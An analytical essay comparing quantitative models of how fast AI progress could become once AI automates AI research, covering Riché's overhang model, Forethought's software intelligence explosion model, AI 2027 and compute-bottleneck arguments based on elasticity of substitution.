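Without the asymmetry, the peak rises by about 10%, because faster spending makes takeoff happen earlier, when more of the software pool is unused. In the invented example, the software left at takeoff rises from 7 to 7.7 OOMs. With the asymmetry, the peak more than doubles, because the company also has a larger computer and can run more AI researchers on it. The two baselines differ slightly because C2 only roughly cancels the investment factor.

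The second increase can be checked against the formula. The peak rises by a factor of 2.17 with the asymmetry and 1.10 without it, so the extra researchers account for a factor of about 2. Since 2 is roughly the fourth root of 15, the formula implies that investment at the threshold must have been about 15 times higher in the faster run, if nearly all the speed comes from software. That would be 1.2 of the 4 OOMs in the investment pool.

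How much the extra investment raises the peak depends heavily on the guess about clones. If research output rose in proportion to the number of copies, with C2 adjusted to keep the baseline at 24, fifteen times the investment would raise the peak to about 100 OOMs a year. If output rose only with the fourth root of the number of copies, the peak would rise to about 37.

Riché describes the speeds as "much more illustrative than predictive" and puts more weight on the relative increases. Even his baseline is 2 orders of magnitude a month, about 24 times the recent pace of all progress.

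### A comparison with Davidson's model

Riché also tested the idea on the interactive version of Davidson's model. Davidson built that model for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, and it simulates software research, hardware research and rising spending on training runs within a growing economy. Riché raised two settings together that control how fast spending on compute grows as a share of world output, one of which applies after a "wake-up" to AI's economic potential. He ran this test with Davidson's best-guess settings and again with a lower training requirement. Faster spending growth led to a higher maximum speed, which is the trend his own model predicts.

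Riché concludes that the two models plausibly agree on the direction, but that this is clearly not enough to show that his own is correct. That seems right. Davidson's model has a very different structure, so the agreement is some evidence for Riché's. But Riché took the size of the investment pool and the date of takeoff from Davidson, and tuned C2 to Davidson's best guess. The test also can't separate the two effects in his model, because faster spending both leaves more software progress unused and increases the number of AI researchers.

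### Why the maximum comes at the first instant

A pool of unused improvements shrinks exponentially when developers use up a constant fraction of what is left in each period. Its contribution to the speed of progress shrinks too, so progress is fastest at the start of takeoff and slows from then on.

In the invented example, let the consumption rates after the threshold be 0.4 a year for investment, 0.5 for hardware and 3 for software. With even use before takeoff, the opening speed is 2 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.5 + 7 × 3, or about 23 OOMs a year. Software supplies 21 of those, but the software pool halves about every 2.8 months. Effective compute therefore grows by 1.7 OOMs in the first month, a rate of 21 a year, but by only 8.5 over the whole first year. The opening speed is roughly accurate only for the first few weeks.

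Riché evaluates his formula only at the start of takeoff, so his result doesn't account for the larger computers companies build as investment rises. These could speed up software research, but not by enough to offset the shrinking software pool. At his rates, the investment pool can supply at most 1.5 OOMs in the first year, which would multiply the software consumption rate by about 2.3. In the example, the software pool becomes 20 times smaller over the same year.

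The height of the peak comes almost directly from Riché's assumption that C1 is 100 times C0, because all three terms of the speed formula contain C1. If he had set C1 at 200 times C0, the peak would have been 51 OOMs a year instead of 25.5. At 10 times C0, it would have been about 2.5, only two and a half times the recent pace. Nothing in the model explains why the multiple should be 100. The ratio between the two runs without the asymmetry is the same for any multiple, which is a good reason to follow Riché's advice and look at relative increases.

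The jump is also instantaneous. The consumption rates stay at their old level when AI can do 89% of cognitive work, and they all rise at once when it can do slightly more. Riché accepts that his rates after the threshold would be largely wrong for the period before it, when returns on investment should determine progress. He doesn't model a transition between the two periods.

A gradual transition would lower the peak, because developers would use up part of the pool before the consumption rate reached its full value. Suppose the software rate in the example climbs steadily from zero to 3 over a year. With the same pool and final rate, software progress then peaks at 7.4 OOMs a year after about seven months, instead of starting at its peak of 21.

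### How well the investment numbers fit

Investment is the easiest part of the model to compare with data. In the baseline, companies use 3.7% of a 4-OOM pool in the first year, or 0.15 OOMs, so spending grows by about 40%. In the faster run, it grows 2.8-fold. Epoch AI finds that the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers has risen 1.9-fold a year since 2019, or 0.28 OOMs a year, which is about halfway between the two runs. The cost of the single most expensive machine rose even faster, from $200 million for Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Frontier in June 2022 to over $7 billion for xAI's Colossus in June 2025. One supercomputer can train many models, so its cost differs from that of a training run, but the baseline still looks too slow to represent normal investment.

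A reader of Riché's post objected that the investment pool isn't fixed. The reader argued that the world's stock of AI chips limits the largest training run, and that spending on chip production was doubling every couple of years. The reader concluded that the model underestimates the benefits of raising spending quickly, which gives the overhang less time to grow. Riché replied that he would see whether he could easily correct this. He had already noted that the pool should grow with the world economy and that he was ignoring this growth.

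The objection is serious for the pool itself. A doubling every two years adds 0.15 OOMs a year, almost exactly what the baseline takes out in its first year, so the investment overhang would hardly shrink before takeoff. But the direct effect on the peak is small. Seventeen years of such growth would add about 2.6 OOMs to the pool. Each of these would raise the opening speed by 0.37 OOMs a year, for a total of only about 1 OOM a year. The takeoff would mainly go further and last longer.

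The peak also depends on the delays. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the usual time to build a data centre at one to two years, which fits Riché's 15 months. Buying chips for an existing site takes roughly half a year. Colossus took only 122 days to build. If every company could match that, the investment delay would fall from 10 months to about 4, and the most that investment could contribute directly to the peak would rise from 1.5 to 3.7 OOMs a year. Better hardware probably takes longer to arrive than extra spending, because a new chip has to be designed, manufactured in large numbers and installed. A longer hardware delay would make software even more important to the peak.

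The idea of an overhang is also weakest for software. A company with unused money can buy more chips tomorrow and knows roughly how many, but an undiscovered algorithm is available only in the sense that nothing in mathematics or physics rules it out. Nearly all of the peak comes from software, but nobody has measured how many OOMs of improvement remain there.

### Whether the first AI researchers would be cheap to run

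The higher of the two peaks depends on a company being able to run many AI researchers as soon as it has trained one. Riché doubts this will fully hold. Developers can often get more out of a model by using more computing each time they run it. For instance, they can let it reason at length or use scaffolding, which is software that organises many calls to a model into one larger task. AI might then reach the takeoff threshold earlier, but with researchers that are very expensive to run.

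Riché gives the example of a company that could run 10,000 AI researchers in 2030. With heavy scaffolding, it might reach the same level of ability a year earlier, but at a thousand times the running cost, so it could run only ten. Riché assumes that output grows with the square root of the number of researchers, so ten would get about 1/32 as much done as 10,000. The company would then use up the remaining room for software improvement more slowly, at what he considers the most dangerous time.

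More recently, MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that saving 1 OOM of training compute takes about 1.4 OOMs more inference compute, the computing needed to run a model. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in inference compute would save about 2 OOMs of training compute. This is roughly two years of progress at the recent pace, so the one-year gain in Riché's example doesn't look too high.

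But scaffolding can replace training only up to a point. In every period MIRI examined, performance stopped improving once a model had used a certain number of tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. Larger models also gained more from each token on harder and longer tasks. AI research consists largely of such tasks, so scaffolding may be a poor substitute for training in the work that matters for takeoff.

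AI researchers may not stay expensive, either. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls rapidly over time, so a company that starts with ten AI researchers could soon afford hundreds. The high initial cost would then lower the peak and also delay part of it. Progress could speed up after takeoff had begun, which Riché's formula rules out because it assumes constant consumption rates.

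### The missing feedback

Riché spent 33 hours on the post, changed its scope several times and warns that it may be wrong in important ways. He acknowledges leaving out the possibility that governments stop the process or that AI loses the ability to improve itself, as well as the human safety research lost when takeoff comes earlier.

The omission that matters most for the peak is that AI researchers in the model never benefit from their own discoveries. Each software improvement uses up some of the remaining room for improvement, but it doesn't make the next AI researcher better or cheaper to run. The number of researchers depends only on investment.

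That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the model. If software became ten times as efficient, the same computer could presumably run about ten times as many copies of an equally capable AI. Under Riché's rule that research output grows with the square root of the number of clones, output would then rise 3.2-fold. The invented example has 7 OOMs of software progress left and starts at 21 OOMs a year. With this feedback added, progress accelerates until less than 1 OOM is left, when it reaches about 3,000 OOMs a year. The whole burst takes under three weeks. The gain over the first month is almost 7 OOMs, compared with 1.5 without feedback.

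Those figures are far too crude to be a forecast. They assume that every software gain makes AI cheaper to run, that experiments need no extra computers, and that new discoveries are used immediately. But they show that the amount of unused room for improvement doesn't set the peak by itself. With the same 7 OOMs of room, progress can be fastest at the very start of takeoff or near its end, depending on whether discoveries speed up the search for more. Davidson and Houlden's Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, puts this feedback at the centre of its model, in which the returns to research fall as software approaches its effective limits.

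## The view that AI improving its own software sets the peak

Davidson and Houlden's model for the research group Forethought calculates how fast progress could become in a feedback loop where better software supplies more automated researchers, which then improve the software further. It builds on Daniel Eth and Davidson's earlier argument that once AI does all of a company's AI research, progress could accelerate through better software alone.

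The loop can be fast because it doesn't require building factories. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

Forethought's simulation begins once a company has replaced each of its human researchers with 30 fast-thinking copies of an AI. From then on, the company's compute stays constant, and nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe or legal. Each doubling of effective compute improves capability by as much as it has in recent years.

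### The law of motion

Let S be the level of software, L the research labour that AI supplies, and C the compute available for experiments. Without the constants that only set the units, the model is

research input: R = L^α × C^(1−α)

software progress: dS/dt = R^λ × S^(1−β)

labour: L = S.

The first line combines thinking, measured as labour, with experiments. A 1% rise in labour raises research input by α%. In the second line, λ allows for researchers getting in each other's way, so doubling research effort less than doubles progress. The exponent β makes improvements harder to find as software gets better. In the third line, better software supplies proportionally more labour, which feeds back into the first line.

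Forethought counts any improvement that helps research as much as doubling the number of AI copies as one doubling of software. On this scale, it estimates that software has recently doubled every 3 months. Training efficiency has doubled only about every 6 months, but each of those doublings counts twice because it makes AI more capable as well as cheaper.

Substituting the first and third lines into the second gives

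growth rate of software = S^(λα−β) × C^(λ(1−α)).

Since C is constant, only the first factor changes. Forethought writes p for λα, the gain from parallel labour, and r for λα/β, the returns to software research. It prefers r to β because historical data on research effort and software progress give a direct estimate of r.

The median values of α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6 give p = 0.3. Each doubling of software doubles the labour, which makes progress 2^0.3 = 1.23 times as fast. But problems also get harder, which slows progress by a factor of 2^(0.3/r), or 1.19 if r is 1.2. Overall, progress becomes 3.5% faster. If r were below 1, the second factor would be larger and progress would slow down.

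### The first few doublings

The simulation needs four numbers: p, the starting value of r, the initial speed-up f, and N, the number of software doublings left before the effective limits. It then repeats three steps:

1. Double the software and add the current doubling time to the clock.
2. Multiply the doubling time by 2^(p(1/r − 1)).
3. Subtract 1/N of its starting value from r.

The third step eventually stops the growth. The returns fall by the same amount each time software doubles, and they reach zero after N doublings, when no further improvement is possible.

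Forethought draws f from a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, and r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. At the median f, the first doubling takes 3/8 of a month, or 11.4 days. The table compares a run that starts at r = 1.2 with one that starts at r = 2.4, which about 18% of the draws exceed. Both runs use f = 8, p = 0.3 and N = 88.

| Doubling | Days taken if r starts at 1.2 | Days taken if r starts at 2.4 |
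|---|---|---|
| First | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Second | 11.0 | 10.1 |
| Third | 10.7 | 9.0 |
| Fourth | 10.3 | 8.0 |

For example, the second doubling in the first run takes 2^(0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1)) = 0.966 times as long as the first. The returns then fall from 1.2 to 1.186, so the third doubling saves slightly less time than the second did.

The two runs are still close after four doublings, which take 43 days in the first and 38 in the second. They separate later, and after 48 doublings, which take slightly more than three and a half months, software in the second run doubles about every five hours.

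### How many doublings are left

The figure of 88 is in different units from Forethought's estimate of the remaining room, which puts the effective limits 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute away, with a middle value of 11. Effective compute has recently grown tenfold a year, so 11 OOMs equals 11 years of progress at that pace.

N is 88, the number of software doublings needed for eleven years' worth of progress through software alone. A footnote in the paper converts years to doublings at four a year, which would make N only 44, but those are doublings of effective compute. Each doubling of training efficiency counts as two doublings of software, so a year's worth of progress takes eight software doublings.

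The paper's results support the higher figure. In 17 to 19% of its runs, at least ten years' worth of progress happens within one year, which takes 80 software doublings. If a year's worth took only four, the highest possible N would be 64, and no run could get that far.

Eight a year is a slight overestimate, because four doublings of effective compute are a factor of 16 rather than 10. Exactly 11 OOMs would be 73 software doublings. Conversions like this matter little when r starts near 1 but a lot when it starts high.

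### A formula for the peak

Progress accelerates as long as each doubling takes less time than the one before, so it is fastest when r has fallen to 1. The derivation below uses Forethought's rules to approximate the peak speed, and is not a published result.

Each time software doubles, the speed of progress doubles p(1 − 1/r) times. If r starts at r₀, then after n doublings it has fallen to r₀(1 − n/N), so it reaches 1 when n = N(1 − 1/r₀). To find the total gain in speed by then, treat the steps as continuous and add them up. Because r falls by r₀/N with each doubling, the sum becomes an integral over r:

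(pN/r₀) × ∫₁^r₀ (1 − 1/r) dr = (pN/r₀) × (r₀ − 1 − ln r₀).

This is the number of times the speed doubles before the peak. Progress starts at f times the recent software pace, so

maximum speed ≈ f × 2^(pN[1 − (1 + ln r₀)/r₀]).

If r₀ is 1 or less, progress never accelerates after the initial jump, and the maximum is f. This happens in about 40% of Forethought's draws.

With r₀ = 1.2, the term in square brackets is 0.0147, the exponent is 0.39, and the maximum is about 10.5 times the recent software pace. With r₀ = 2.4, the term is 0.219, the exponent is 5.8, and the maximum is about 437 times that pace. Calculating the steps one at a time gives maximums of about 10.7 and 460, so the approximation is good enough.

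Software progress has recently added about half an OOM of effective compute a year, so these peaks are about 5 and 220 OOMs a year. Riché's model, without its extra researchers, peaked at 25 OOMs a year. With the other settings unchanged, r would have to start at about 1.7 to match that here, and roughly a third of Forethought's draws for r start above 1.7.

The next table shows the maximum as a multiple of the recent pace of software progress, for different starting returns and amounts of room, with f = 8 and p = 0.3 throughout.

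| Starting r | 6 OOMs of room | 11 OOMs of room | 16 OOMs of room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1.2 | 9.3 | 10.5 | 12 |
| 2.4 | 71 | 437 | 2,700 |
| 3.6 | 310 | 6,500 | 140,000 |

At the median r of 1.2, the distance to the limits hardly affects the peak. A small fall in r brings it below 1, so progress starts to slow after about 15 of the 88 doublings, with more than nine OOMs of possible improvement left. The peak depends mostly on the initial speed-up, f, so f is the most useful quantity to estimate in this case.

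At 2.4, each extra order of magnitude of room multiplies the peak by about 1.4. The unused room that dominates Riché's model therefore matters here too, but only if returns are high enough to keep progress accelerating through most of it. The bottom right figure suggests that the formula is unreliable there, because software would have to double about once a minute, and no company could test a new algorithm that quickly.

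### Short peaks and year-long averages

Forethought reports how much progress occurs in a year or in four months, rather than the speed at an instant. This choice barely affects one of the two runs but greatly affects the other. These are the highest speeds in each run, as multiples of the recent pace of software progress.

| Averaged over | r starts at 1.2 | r starts at 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| An instant | 10.5 | 437 |
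| One month | 10.5 | 168 |
| Four months | 10.3 | 57 |
| One year | 8.7 | 20 |

The first run has a low, broad peak, and progress stays within about a third of its maximum speed for most of a year. In the second run, progress is faster than half its maximum for only about eight days. By the end of the year, hardly any room for improvement remains and software has almost stopped improving.

If people need a month to understand a new system, they fall about 0.4 OOMs behind in the first run and 7 OOMs behind in the second. The year-long averages of the two runs differ by only a little more than a factor of two.

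Forethought gets its overall results by simulating many randomly drawn sets of parameters. It reports the results in years of total AI progress at the recent pace. It assumes that software has supplied half of that progress, so three years of total progress in one year means that software improves six times as fast as before.

| Progress at the recent pace | Chance of fitting into one year | Chance of fitting into four months |
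|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | about 18% | 12–14% |

Ten years' worth of progress in four months requires an average of 60 times the recent software pace, so the peak must be at least that high in the 12 to 14% of runs where this happens. Most of the runs that fit ten years of progress into one year also fit it into four months, so very fast takeoffs in this model tend to happen in a short burst.

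Three years' worth of progress is about the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, or between ChatGPT and o3, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models. Forethought also cites a rough guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt about the effect of six years' worth, or a millionfold increase in effective compute. A company with 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, could end up with 30 million, each thinking at 120 times human speed and far more capable than any human expert.

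Forethought concludes that progress averaged over a year won't be 30 times as fast as before without a major change in how developers build AI. This follows mainly from the assumption that at most 16 years' worth of progress remains, so no year can contain 30. The conclusion doesn't limit the peak speed over shorter periods. The run that starts at r = 2.4 briefly reaches more than 200 times the recent pace of all progress, but it fits only about ten years' worth into its fastest year.

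### How much depends on the falling returns

Nobody has measured how returns to research change as software nears its limits. Forethought assumes they fall in a straight line, but says this could easily be very wrong in either direction.

If r stays at 1.2 until software is within one order of magnitude of its limits, each of the first 80 doublings raises the speed by 3.5%, which compounds to a factor of 16. The maximum speed is then 128 times the recent pace of software progress instead of 10.5 times, with the same starting returns and the same distance to the limits. The modest peak in the median case therefore depends on returns starting to fall immediately.

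The estimated peak could equally be too high, because returns could worsen long before software nears its limits, for instance if large improvements need experiments too large for the company's computers. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom Forethought cites as sceptics, doubt that an acceleration would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. If it stopped there, the run that starts at r = 2.4 would peak at about 20 times the recent software pace instead of 437 times.

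Leaving out growth in compute probably matters less for the peak. The model's exponents imply that doubling the compute for experiments makes software progress 1.23 times as fast, or about 1.5 times as fast if the extra chips also run more AI researchers. If compute kept growing by half an OOM a year, the extra compute would have raised the speed by only 20 to 30% by the time the two runs reached their peaks, after about four and a half months and three and a half months. Compute growth would matter much more in a takeoff that lasted years. It could also keep progress accelerating for a while after r had fallen below 1.

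The fixed mix of labour and experiments is a more serious simplification. In Forethought's law, enough extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of compute. If in reality it can't, the speed stops rising long before the formula implies. The results barely change in a variant of the model where companies also shorten their training runs as progress accelerates.

Measuring AI by the labour it supplies also leaves out gains in intelligence. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that models in which AI only becomes more efficient describe a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards them as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. Forethought's model partly addresses this objection by converting gains in capability into an equivalent number of extra copies, but the conversion rate is uncertain.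 Toy machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings of copies, while studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Some problems may also need a brilliant researcher whom no number of ordinary ones can replace.

### AI 2027's faster forecast

The AI Futures Project expects a faster takeoff. Its scenario *AI 2027* relies less on estimates of r. The forecasters estimate how long human researchers would need to develop superhuman AI without AI assistance, and how much AI at different capability levels would speed up the work.

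Forethought reports that a superhuman coder, which matches the best humans at programming but is weaker at choosing what to research, would make software progress 5 times as fast. A superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human at every part of the job, would make it 417 times as fast. The forecasters reached these figures by listing specific gains, such as smaller experiments, better choices of what to test and less wasted compute, and they explicitly accounted for limited computing power.

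At 417 times the recent software pace, a year's worth of software progress takes 21 hours. That speed is close to the peak of 437 in the run that starts at r = 2.4, but AI 2027 reaches it much earlier. Forethought's rough conversion between expertise and effective compute puts the best human researcher about 1.5 orders of magnitude above the AI that starts its simulation. At that point, software progress in the r = 2.4 run is only about 32 times the recent pace. The two models therefore differ most in the value they assign to research skill. In AI 2027, replacing good researchers with superb ones speeds up progress far more than adding the equivalent number of good ones.

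The scenario's dates suggest slower progress than its multipliers do. Its median forecast allows eight months to get from the superhuman coder to a "superintelligent AI researcher", which surpasses the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher at a leading company. Forethought estimates that this step equals about six years of progress at the recent pace. AI then takes five more months to reach superintelligence in every cognitive field, which Forethought guesses is equivalent to another four years of progress.

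Six years of progress in 8 months is nine times the recent overall pace, or 18 times the recent software pace if all the progress comes from software. At a constant multiplier of 5, the same progress would take 2.4 years, and at 417 it would take ten or eleven days. Taken at face value, the two multipliers imply that AI stays below the level of the best human researchers for most of the 8 months, then makes the remaining progress in days. But a median date isn't a simulated path, and the forecasters may have allowed for delays that the multipliers don't include.

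Forethought gives about a 20% chance to a takeoff faster than AI 2027's median forecast. It calls the comparison very rough because the wider estimate depends on guesses about how many orders of magnitude separate a median researcher from the best one. The comparison is also of average speeds over about a year, and the two models are much closer on those than on the speed of the fastest week.

### The joint paper of September 2026

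Chan and colleagues bring the argument to policymakers. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Davidson and Eth are also among them, so the paper isn't independent support for their earlier work, but it does show that people who build frontier AI have taken up the idea.

Preliminary and sometimes mixed evidence suggests that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Chan and colleagues think AI will probably automate most of this research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They add that the gains from automation so far haven't been large enough to start an intelligence explosion, although newer systems are probably getting close.

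Their estimate of the AI workforce shows how large the initial jump could be. OpenAI alone can generate around 10 trillion tokens a day. In one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours, a human working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for an error of a factor of ten either way gives 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of human researchers that frontier companies now employ. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

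The paper names four things that could hold progress back: improvements that get harder to find, limited compute and data, tasks that AI can't yet do, and processes that take time, such as training runs. It describes the evidence on compute as mixed and has no direct evidence on how much slow processes would matter.

A supplement works out how quickly progress could accelerate if only the first of these applied. It uses nearly the same law as Forethought, but without the compute term:

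dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β),

where A is software quality. Averaging estimates for three areas of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of A then multiplies the speed by 2^0.39 = 1.31 and takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, as software doublings do now, the pace is ten times as fast after eight or nine doublings, or about 17 months. A year's worth of progress then takes five weeks.

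That result is not a maximum speed, because progress in the calculation keeps accelerating after it. The doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 19 months, so the equation predicts infinite speed only two months after the tenfold pace. Chan and colleagues say that r must eventually fall below 1, but the calculation keeps it constant and includes no limits. The calculation is conservative in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out the immediate jump that millions of extra researchers might bring. If progress began eight times as fast, the same tenfold acceleration would take about two months.

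The high value of λ has the opposite effect. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if each became more productive with more colleagues. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own warning that extra researchers may duplicate each other's efforts. Ord gives 1 as the usual upper limit for this exponent. Models with the same r can differ enormously in how quickly progress accelerates, depending on λ. With r still at 1.4, lowering λ to 1 lengthens the 17 months to about 23, and using Forethought's value of 0.3, which also allows for the need for experiments, lengthens them to about six years.

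The form of the equation also matters. In both models, the growth rate of software rises as a power of its level, A, but Ord points out that nothing guarantees this. If the growth rate rose only with the logarithm of A, growth would still be faster than exponential, but A would never become infinite in finite time. If A rose from 10 to 10,000, the growth rate would be multiplied by four under the logarithmic form and by about 15 under the supplement's power law. The two forms are hard to distinguish using data from a period of fairly steady growth.

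Chan and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. Economists have mostly tested such models on growth of a few per cent a year. The models may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labour, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. At the peak of the run that starts at r = 2.4, software doubles every five hours, which leaves people or AIs very little time to run an experiment and learn from it.

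## The view that compute and training time cap the peak

Software that doubles every five hours would need a steady supply of tested ideas, and many sceptics of a fast takeoff think testing is the slow part of AI research. Finding out whether a new training method beats the old one requires training a model with it, which takes chips. The benefits of the best ideas may appear only in tests nearly as large as the training run of a leading model. If a million extra researchers had to share the same chips, they would spend much of their time waiting to use them.

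Automated researchers could use their chips more carefully, but only up to a point. As the easy improvements run out, finding harder ones takes more or larger experiments. On this view, progress jumps when AI takes over research, then slows down because the number of chips hasn't changed.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish three uses of compute in AI development: running experiments, running the AI systems that do research, and training their successors. A shortage of compute for any of these could weaken the feedback from better AI to faster research. Models of takeoff often leave out such shortages. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) works out when AI labour can replace human labour, but its author warns that experimental compute could be a strong complement to that labour, a bottleneck the model doesn't cover.

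### A ceiling on research speed

Economists describe bottlenecks like this with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. Let K be the compute for experiments and L the research labour, with both equal to 1 today. If the two have equal weight, then

research input = (0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The exponent ρ (rho) describes how easily compute and labour can replace each other. It determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is the percentage by which a company changes its ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by 1%. The inputs are complements if σ is below 1 (so ρ is negative) and substitutes if σ is above 1.

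If compute is held at 1 while labour grows without limit, a negative ρ makes L^ρ shrink towards zero, and research input approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). It can't exceed that ceiling, however many researchers are added or however good they are. In its main model, Forethought assumes that σ is exactly 1, which turns the formula into the square root of K × L and removes the ceiling.

| ρ | σ | Research input with 1,000 times the labour | With a million times | With unlimited labour |
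|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |

The ceiling is proportional to compute, so a company with twice as many chips has a ceiling twice as high.

The ceiling on speed differs from the ceiling on research input because, in Forethought's law of motion, progress rises with research input to the power λ. At the median λ of 0.6, if research input can reach at most 32 times today's level, software progress can be only 8 times as fast as today, or about 4 OOMs a year.

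Erdil and Barnett made the best-known version of this argument in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They admit that nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research, so they borrow one from manufacturing. Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US factories at 0.7, which makes ρ about −0.4. This is why they doubt that an acceleration would last for even one order of magnitude.

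In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson reconstructs the argument. Treating research input as the speed of progress, he finds that a ρ of −0.4 limits software progress to about six times its present pace, or 3 OOMs a year. He has heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times the present pace.

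Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, reach a sceptical result without assuming a ceiling. They set σ at 1 but give compute more weight than labour. In a competitive market, an input's weight should equal its share of spending, and they guess that compute takes about two thirds of what AI companies spend on research. Doubling labour alone then achieves only a third as much as doubling both inputs. They therefore divide their estimates of the returns to research by three, which puts all of them below 1. With returns below 1, progress is fastest just after AI takes over the research and slows after that.

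### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ in AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering each company's headcount, wages, compute and compute prices.

Their method assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of people and chips. Chips have become far cheaper relative to wages. If chips can easily replace people, companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee. If research needs the two in fixed proportions, the ratio should hardly have moved. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimate

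ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/c) + constant,

where K is research compute, H is headcount, w is the wage and c is the price of compute. They find a σ of 2.58, so compute per employee rose by about 2.6% for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute. With a σ that high, a shortage of compute puts no ceiling on research.

They then try a version that counts experiments instead of chips. An experiment may be informative only if it is some fixed fraction of the size of a leading model. The input that matters would then be the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is research compute divided by training compute. With this version, they estimate σ at −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company also runs more experiments.

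The two versions disagree because they treat the same spending as a response to opposite price changes. Over the decade, wages became a smaller part of research costs. A unit of compute got cheaper, so the shift towards compute looks like companies replacing an expensive input with a cheap one. But leading models grew so fast that the cost of an experiment at a fixed fraction of their size rose faster than wages. If companies spent a larger share of their budgets on such experiments even as they became more expensive, they probably couldn't replace them with more researchers.

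The data are not good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, so they warn that their estimate for that version could be badly wrong. The regression explains 98% of the variation, but some of that fit is automatic, because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

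The high estimate is also shaky. It falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onwards, with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1. A different way of calculating the price of compute lowers the estimate to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe that result as qualitatively similar, but any σ below 1 implies a ceiling. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 implies a ceiling of roughly 300 times today's research input.

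In Whitfill and Wu's model, a σ below 1 rules out explosive growth unless each improvement makes the next one easier to find. They consider that exception implausible because it would allow a fixed number of human researchers to cause an explosion without help from AI.

### How AI researchers might get around a shortage of compute

Davidson thinks ρ is probably closer to zero in AI research than in manufacturing. Economists usually estimate it from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while a takeoff would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude. Their estimates measure the effect of more workers, but a takeoff would also bring smarter and faster ones.

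Estimates that cover longer periods also find weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because companies eventually reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful. Reorganising a factory can take years, but Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise AI research in days or weeks.

Davidson also notes that researchers could do more with the chips they already have by testing ideas on smaller models and extrapolating, stopping failing experiments early, designing each experiment better, and making every part of the software run faster. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of a smaller experiment, so estimates from manufacturing may exaggerate the bottleneck. After considering these options and discussing them with AI researchers, he finds it implausible that unlimited research labour would speed up software progress by less than a factor of 10. He also doubts, less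 firmly, that the limit is below 30. A limit of about 30 corresponds to a ρ of −0.2, so he concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

Much of that estimate rests on Davidson's intuition about how fast research could go, which is what is in dispute. He concedes that a sceptic could accept a low maximum.

His argument about efficiency doesn't depend on that judgment. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on AI of a given capability. Labour and experiments then both double, and doubling both inputs to a CES function doubles its output, whatever ρ is. So the ceiling rises as the software improves and never stops progress.

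A sceptic can answer that experiments have to keep up with the leading models. Better software makes both more powerful, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Davidson replies that this number has fallen over the past decade, because training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. If such experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed.

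That is a good argument against the most extreme version of the bottleneck, but it's weaker against a moderate one, because the number of researchers grew over the same period and could have made up for some of the loss. The worldwide count may also be misleading. If a company spends 100 times as much on both its leading model and its experiments, it can run as many experiments as before at a thousandth of the leading model's size.

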